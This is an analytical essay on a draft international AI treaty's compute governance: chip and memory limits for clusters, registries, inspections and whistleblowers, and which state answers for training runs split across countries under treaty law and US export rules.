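A ban on large training runs achieves little if a developer can train without anyone knowing. Under the draft, any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents must therefore be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. To work out what they can do, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at twice its 16-bit speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

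16 × 2 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so using 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a run's total. With 16-bit arithmetic and the 40% utilisation from earlier examples, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about five years.

Like the speed limit that Seferis and Fist propose for cloud customers, the chip limit still works if a developer pauses between stages. It does less to enforce the ban on large post-training runs, since 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues suggest that the chip limit may have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, but that would only double the time to about 20 weeks.

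Better algorithms also weaken the limit. If they kept making training three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to compensate. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI training much more efficient. It also restricts research into distributed training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, which could include further work on DiLoCo. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision.

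### Which chips form one cluster

The chip limit needs its own aggregation rule, because an owner can keep chips in several places. Under the draft, chips belong to the same cluster if any of these is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- They are connected in order to work on something together.

Two servers with eight H100s each in one building are therefore exactly at the limit and don't need registration, but a third would put them above it. A B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100, so a single server with eight B200s is above the limit. Each participant in Covenant-72B had at least eight B200s and would have had to register its machine.

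Robi Rahman of MIRI explains in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the bandwidth figure is higher than almost any internet connection outside a data centre provides, but lower than the bandwidth of the links developers normally use for training. The condition about working together has no minimum speed, so the draft already prohibited unregistered sites from training a large model over slow connections. Enforcing that condition is harder, because an inspector who finds one small site still has to show that it works with others.

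The draft also forbids governments from breaking up or reassigning clusters so that they no longer need registration. This resembles the ban on structuring cash transactions, but it applies to states. An inspector would need to know which chips were previously clustered together, and a university that divided 24 chips between two departments might have to explain why.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman found that distributed training could exceed the draft's limit under the original cluster rule, at a cost that rises steeply with the compute used.

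### A second limit on memory

In response, MIRI added a memory limit to the definition in April 2026. A cluster would also need registration if its chips together had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. That is the total for 16 H100s. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published a month later, still gives only the speed limit.

Memory matters because a site that trains its own copy of a model has to store the gradient and the optimizer's two running averages as well as the weights. If the weight and gradient take 2 bytes each and the averages take 4 bytes each, the total is 12 bytes per weight. The example model would need 2,400 gigabytes, nearly twice the limit, not counting working space. The ratio of memory to speed varies between chips, so a limit on speed alone doesn't firmly limit model size.

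Rahman estimates that the memory limit cuts the largest model that fits on one unregistered site by about 60%. A developer would then have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, or divide each copy among several sites, which requires much more communication. It would need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality. The paper puts the cost increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, while MIRI's earlier article said the cost would nearly double.

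A 50% higher price may not deter a government or a rich company. The extra sites probably help investigators more than the higher price does, because each site needs equipment, a building and people to maintain it.

### Chip registries, location checks and licences that expire

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when the chip changes hands or goes out of use. The cluster rule adds up chips that are close together or connected, while a registry could add up all of an owner's chips, wherever they are. An authority could then ask what the chips are for without first proving that the sites work together. As with a developer-wide compute budget, the authority would need to know about subsidiaries and partners, and the total would include unrelated work.

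Rahman considers a chip registry especially effective against distributed training, which needs more chips than training in a single data centre to get the same result. The draft treaty doesn't require governments to register every chip, but they must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to be unaccounted for once governments have registered the clusters.

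A registry shows where a chip should be. To check where it is, a trusted server could send the chip a coded question and measure how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A response after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and servers in several places can narrow down its location. If many chips stopped responding at once, the authority would know that something was wrong.

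Chips could also carry licences that expire. A chip would stop working unless the authority renewed its licence, so an owner couldn't simply ignore the rules. A related mechanism would let chips communicate quickly only within an approved group.

Today's chips don't have these mechanisms, and Rahman notes that manufacturers can't add them to existing chips without suitable firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. The mechanisms would therefore not cover many older chips for as long as those chips remain useful. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think engineers could modify existing chips within one or two years, once the security technology exists and governments know where the chips are. They expect developing that technology to take another two to five years.

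### Whistleblowers, inspections and financial records

Encouraging whistleblowers needs no new hardware. The draft would protect people who report violations from retaliation, offer them asylum and cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports. Rahman would also pay them, and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. According to his paper, the US Senate has passed a bill with similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Scher and colleagues warn that some governments may see such payments as bribing people to betray their country.

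Governments could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to allow access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. That is close to the 18 a year that the United States and Russia conducted under their nuclear agreement, but there could be far more suspected sites. Rahman recommends inspecting connected sites together, because some systems can continue training after losing one. A single network could then use up a year's inspections, and the memory limit makes this more likely by increasing the number of sites.

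Financial investigators could look for the purchases instead. Large-scale distributed training requires chips worth millions or even billions of dollars, as well as buildings and staff. Rahman compares searching for undisclosed purchases to searching for structured cash deposits, and expects it to work best against private buyers in market economies. The IRS has seized money from lawful businesses when enforcing the rules against structuring, which is a reason for caution.

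The paper rates most of these measures:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

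Rahman based these ratings on his own judgement rather than on trials. He advises against limiting internet speeds, because authorities can't audit every broadband customer and a useful limit would slow ordinary households. He also considers traffic monitoring weak, because most traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see only how much data moves and where it goes. No single measure would stop a determined state, but he expects a combination to make such an operation detectable.

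### How reliable the estimates are

Rahman's results come from a simulator, and the largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used about a hundredth of the compute of runs he considers feasible. He based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. His largest cases have up to 300 times as many parameters and 250 times as many copies. The penalty for averaging many copies causes most of the loss in his simulator, and Charles and colleagues measured that penalty with at most eight copies.

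Converting differences in loss into compute adds more uncertainty, because the scaling law used also comes from smaller runs. Distributed training could turn out better or worse than he predicts. He considers the general finding robust but says the exact values are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. He also assumes that developers have enough good training data, which may be too optimistic at that scale.

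The treaty itself would change how long a useful run can last. Rahman adapts Epoch AI's argument about the longest worthwhile training run and includes growth in spending. At current rates, he gets about 4.5 months. With the treaty in force, he assumes that hardware improves by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and spending by 3%:

1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2.03 years, or 740 days

The draft relies partly on the fact that 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A treaty that slowed AI progress would make such a long run more worthwhile, though a longer run gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to discover it. Rahman says his general conclusion would hold even if training had to finish within six months.

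### What small owners would have to do

Few households would exceed the chip limit. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the computing power of most home computers, so the limit of 16 H100s equals roughly 50 to 160 such machines. But the limit is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, and an ordinary lab could exceed it by buying one new server.

Under the draft treaty, governments would update the chip register every 90 days, and owners would need approval to move chips, normally with 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors confirmed their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the draft's consolidation plan would require clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move to shared, monitored facilities. Their owners could still use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome,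 because many customers already rent chips remotely. The move would be harder for a hospital that bought its own chips so that patient data would stay on site.

The memory limit would affect more owners. A lab with 24 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, has only about 7.6 H100-equivalents of speed, but it would have to register because it has 1,920 gigabytes of memory. Rahman expects the burden to be small. He says in one place that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, but that contradicts his own limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

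Governments could reduce the burden by buying chips, subsidising electricity in shared facilities or exempting clusters that can't be used for general AI training. The draft suggests compensation but doesn't guarantee it.

### Finding chips already sold

Monitoring factories can account for new chips, but not for the ones that customers already have. The draft's plan starts with the largest clusters:

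| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | None |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about when a cluster could first reach the banned amount of compute. This order is sensible, but it conflicts with Article V of the draft, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit.

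The two-year deadline seems more realistic for small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but say those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Sales records may not show where those chips are now.

Scher and colleagues argue that this search is worthwhile even if new chips soon far outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, not on their share of the world's total. That is a good reason to find large stocks of old chips, but a weaker reason to spend years on the smallest clusters, and a lower limit would add even more of those to the search.

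### States outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines to make them, to countries that didn't join. Those countries would have trouble buying elsewhere because Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a type of machine essential for producing them. Members could keep using chips under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join. The agreement depends on China joining, partly because China is developing its own supply chain.

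Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how the chips are used. The draft leaves open the possibility of banning such rentals. The members' chip registry would not cover chips a non-member already has, so members would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence and sales records. If they found a serious attempt to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facilities.

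Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the agreement as a defensive coalition and cites former rivals who united against a common threat. The comparison holds only if governments share the drafters' view of the danger. Some may see a greater threat in giving up advanced AI or letting the United States and China control the agreement. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its covered clusters. It might refuse, and North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty shows that sanctions don't always work.

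### Other objections and the drafters' replies

Some critics fear that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen but consider it less dangerous than allowing a few people to control superintelligence. This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon more than those who don't. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, but the draft leaves most domestic safeguards to each government.

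The opposite criticism is that the draft is too permissive because it lets large data centres keep operating. A country that broke the agreement could start training immediately, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if its chips and factories had been destroyed. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the benefits of existing models and trust inspectors to detect a violation. By their own figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, so monitoring would have to be continuous.

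Registration also doesn't show what a chip is doing. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. The draft would let inspectors limit the bandwidth between registered chips so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones in the usual way. This limit works less well against reinforcement learning, which can use slow connections. The draft has other options, including requiring owners to declare their work and letting inspectors rerun samples of it. These checks would be more useful than a bandwidth limit for reinforcement learning rollouts.

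## Which state answers for a training run in several countries

MIRI's draft treaty has one limit for each training run, wherever the chips are. A treaty that instead gave each state its own limit on training would need a rule for runs in which the developer is in one country and the chips are in others.

### Developers that train abroad

Cursor has itself confirmed such an arrangement for Composer 2, which learned from rollouts generated in both the United States and Europe.

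The evidence about Chinese companies that rent restricted Nvidia chips abroad is weaker, although they have attracted more attention. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that the two companies trained their latest language models partly in Singapore and Malaysia, in data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. The newspaper's unnamed sources, who knew about the arrangements, described a steady move abroad since April 2025, when the US government tightened controls on a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. They said DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans to keep training in China.

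In November 2026, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve more foreign computing before the rules tightened. This claim also came from unnamed sources, but the article cites company filings in Singapore showing that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed has faced suspicions that it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips, and denies illegally diverting any to China. The filings don't establish that Alibaba trained a model on either company's chips.

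The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The article also mentions a former OpenAI researcher's claim on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even if true, the claim doesn't show where the chips were. None of these reports gives the amount of compute a company used in each country, the figure needed to apply a limit to each state.

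### Five tests of responsibility

Suppose a treaty allows each state 10^25 FLOP of training a year. A developer in state D orders the example model, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Data centres in state A do 50% of the work, those in B do 30% and those in C do 20%. A cloud company from a fifth state, E, owns the chips in A and B, and a local company owns those in C. The developer alone decides who may use the weights. Half its engineers are citizens of D and half are citizens of B.

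The table shows how much of the run each test assigns to each state, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Developer's headquarters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | D |
| Ownership of the chips | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | E |
| Control of the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | D |
| Nationality of the staff | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | None |

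The case for assigning responsibility by location is that the host state's officials can enter the building, read the meters and switch off the chips. But state A's share only just reaches its limit, so no state has to act, even though the finished model is twice as large as any one of them could allow. Spreading the work over more countries would lower each host's share further.

A headquarters test assigns the whole run to the state whose company planned it and will use the result. The company can't change the run's compute total by moving jobs between countries. It could move its head office or order the run through a foreign subsidiary, so the test has to apply to the ultimate parent company. The test also gives the headquarters state a duty that state can't fully enforce alone, because its inspectors need another state's permission to visit a data centre there.

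Who owns the chips is a poor guide to who is responsible for the model. E would exceed its limit because one of its companies rented out hardware, perhaps without knowing what the customer was training. A state with a large cloud industry would use up its allowance on other countries' models.

A test based on control of the weights comes closest to identifying who could misuse the model. Control should mean the power to decide whether to use, share or delete the weights, rather than possession of a copy, because each site usually needs a copy during training. The developer will usually have that power, so the result matches the headquarters test until the developer sells the model or publishes it, and once it is published nobody controls every copy.

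Dividing compute among states by the engineers' nationality gives an arbitrary result. In the example, hiring one more citizen of D would put D above its limit without changing the model. Nationality is more useful for deciding whom a state can prosecute.

### When two tests apply at once

A treaty that applied both the location and headquarters tests would count a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP twice, recording 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. This does no harm if inspectors compare each state's total only with that state's limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention already double counts in this way. It allows each member to acquire at most one tonne a year of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes, such as medical research, and counts both what the member makes and what it receives from abroad. A chemical that one member makes and ships to another therefore counts towards both members' totals.

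Double counting causes errors in a worldwide total, so that total should use only the location figures. It could also inflate the total for a state that both hosts part of the run and is home to the developer's headquarters. If the developer moved C's 20% of the work to D, adding the results of the two tests would give D 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the entire run. The rule should count each operation only once in each state's total.

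The effect on host states is harder to fix. State A has used its whole allowance on a foreign company's model. If a company from A also trained a small model abroad with 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP, A would exceed its limit, although neither A nor any of its companies controls a large model. Host states would have a reason to turn foreign customers away or charge them for the allowance.

A treaty could avoid this by counting compute toward the limit of the state where the company is headquartered, and requiring host states only to report and inspect. D would then be above its limit, and A would keep its allowance for its own companies. A treaty could also set the limit per model, as MIRI does. The example run would then break a limit of 10^25 FLOP however many states took part, and the tests would only settle which of them had to stop it.

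### What the law of state responsibility provides

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under these articles, a state is responsible for an act that counts as its own and breaks one of its international obligations. A private company's conduct normally doesn't count as an act of the state where the company operates or has its head office.

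Article 8 makes an exception when the company acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, which is difficult to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. This support did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because it would have needed effective control over the operations in which they committed them. By that standard, a government that subsidised a data centre would not become responsible for everything the centre's customers trained.

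The articles therefore leave the choice between location and headquarters to the treaty, which must specify what each state has to prevent. If the treaty requires D to keep its companies within the limit at home and abroad, D breaks it by failing to do so, whether or not D's government ordered the run. The treaty must also specify whether D has to guarantee that result or only make reasonable efforts to achieve it.

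Under Article 16, a host state could be responsible for assisting another state's breach if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the host did it. The Commission's commentary adds that the host must intend to facilitate the breach. If A's government arranged power and chips so that D could exceed its limit, these conditions might hold. They would probably not hold if A merely allowed a private data centre to accept the job. If D is not a party to the treaty, D commits no breach for A to assist.

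When several states are responsible for the same breach, Article 47 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility lets an injured state hold each of them responsible, though it can't recover more than its total loss. This rule suits a jointly planned training run better than dividing responsibility by each state's share of the compute, because a state that does half the training doesn't produce half of a dangerous model.

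Article 15 covers breaches made up of several acts that are unlawful only in combination. Such a breach occurs when the act that completes it takes place, and it then extends back to the first act in the series. The Commission had large patterns of conduct in mind, such as genocide and apartheid, but a limit on cumulative compute has a similar structure. The example run passes 10^25 FLOP halfway through, so D's breach could occur then and extend back over the earlier training.

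### Binding nationals abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can cover private conduct that the general rules leave out. Under Article VII, each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. It must also extend its criminal law to its citizens anywhere in the world. The convention thus uses both location and nationality, and a government doesn't have to prove which matters more.

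A similar duty in an AI treaty would let D prosecute its citizens for work on a banned run in A. D couldn't prosecute the other half of the engineering team this way, so B would need to prosecute its own citizens, or A would have to act against everyone on its territory. Article VII's duty on conduct abroad also covers only people. A company that ordered a run from its head office in D would probably be acting in D anyway, but a foreign subsidiary that planned and carried out the work might not be. An AI treaty would therefore need to cover companies and their subsidiaries explicitly.

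The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making a chemical weapon in any quantity, so a prosecutor doesn't have to add up what several states did. But an engineer working on a training run in state A might honestly not know that the other sites would take the run above the limit. It would be fairer to place the criminal duty on those who approve the whole run.

### How American export rules came to use headquarters

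American export regulators have faced the same choice of tests. BIS's earlier advice, issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, was that export rules didn't cover rented computing, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule from November 2023 required sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Hogan Lovells reports that BIS later issued guidance on whether this requirement still applied after the agency stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting.

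The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, addressed rented computing directly. It told companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country wanted computing services to train a covered model. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Because the threshold applied to the model's total training and the warning sign depended on where the customer was headquartered, spreading the training over three countries would not have changed the result.

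BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and issued narrower guidance the same month. Under the guidance, suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a foreign data centre would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of companies from China or another embargoed country. This did not cover ordinary commercial training. The guidance also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, 10 megawatts could run about 6,700 chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in around six weeks.

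The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and extended the headquarters test to rented computing, with a limit equal to 758 H100s. Finishing the example run in 58 days takes 5,000 H100s in A, 3,000 in B and 2,000 in C. If D were China, each data centre would exceed the limit on its own, so even the host with the smallest share would need an American licence.

The United States can demand this in other countries because its export rules follow American technology. When a data centre in A starts serving a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though nobody moves them. The operator needs a licence even if it did not import them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn buyers about this in advance. Responsibility depends on where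 the technology came from as well as where the customer has its headquarters. This works while most advanced chips contain American technology, but it wouldn't cover a run on Chinese-made chips.

### Disputes over the new rule

BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rented chips. In its view, sellers have needed a licence since then if a restricted company was a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of the centre's compute. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable, and many companies had thought renting was legal.

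The older test is also based on a company's share of a data centre, which is a poor measure of the size of its training run. A company that rents 5,000 of a data centre's 8,000 chips is the main user, but one that rents 3,000 of 10,000 is not. The newer limit applies to the amount of computing power, which is a better measure.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, and applying by that date is not enough.

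Congress has not settled whether BIS has the authority to regulate rented computing. The Business Times reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had still not passed it in November. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both chambers will have to start again.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The American rule also affects countries that host data centres but had no say in it. In The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, most analysts expected Malaysia to lose the most investment. A treaty could apply one test to every member, including the country that designs the chips,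 whereas the American rule leaves out data centres in the United States.

### What each test requires inspectors to know

| Test | Facts to establish | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Which chips worked on the run, and for how long | Chip registers, location checks, operators' logs |
| Developer's headquarters | Who ordered the run, and who ultimately owns that company | Contracts, company registers, customer checks |
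| Ownership of the chips | Who owned each chip at the time | Sales and lease documents |
| Control of the weights | Who can use, share or delete them | Access logs, licences, checkpoint checksums |
| Nationality of the staff | Who worked on the run, and their citizenship | Payroll and immigration records |

Location is the easiest test to check on site, but A's inspectors would find only half of the run. The headquarters test needs fewer visits but more paperwork, as American rules illustrate. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants for certain chip-export licences to list remote users from China and seven other places, including users whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those places. The ownership checks in the later rule on rented computing are partly meant to cover companies that restructure or spin off a business.

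Even knowing every customer's name and parent company may not reveal who a model is for, because a company in A might rent the chips and train it for the developer in D. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to need information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not entitle them to. The firm also finds it unclear whether the rule adds together the computing that separate restricted customers use. A training limit should count two subsidiaries together if they work on the same model, but not two unrelated companies from D, unless the treaty limits D's national total.

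Using both kinds of records would help more than using either alone. The developer would declare the whole run to D and give the run an identifier, and each host would report the compute its data centres supplied under that identifier. In the example, the hosts' figures should add up to (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4) × 10^25 = 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer declared much less than the hosts' total, or the hosts' total fell short of the declaration, an inspector would know to ask about a missing job or site. States would have to share these figures, and some would object that sharing them reveals commercial secrets or the capacity of sensitive data centres.

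### Joint runs and states outside the agreement

Suppose companies from D and a sixth state, F, order the example run together and each pay for half. As with joint ventures between developers, the treaty should count the run's full compute toward both home states, because splitting it would put each of them exactly at the limit.

MIRI's draft doesn't need to divide the compute, because its limit applies to the whole run. The difficulty is finding out about sites in countries that haven't joined. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP per run, members would still see 1.6 × 10^25 if C stayed outside, which is enough to show a breach. If A stayed outside, they would see only B's and C's work, which comes to exactly 10^25. If D was a member, it could require its company to report the rest.

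If D never accepted a limit, a headquarters test assigns the whole run to D, so no limit applies to it. Under a location test, A, B and C have all complied. Per-state limits therefore need a special rule for customers from non-member states. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to transfer the most dangerous chemicals it covers to non-members, while MIRI's draft would let non-members rent chips under supervision.

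A member that rents chips to an outsider could count the entire run against the limit, including work done elsewhere. A, B and C would then each have to refuse the job once they knew its full size. To find that out, they could require the customer to declare every other site before training begins and to let inspectors see the run's central log. If both A and D were outside, the customer might make a false declaration, and B and C would have no records of their own to check A's half of the work. They could still refuse to supply the other half unless they were given access to the log.
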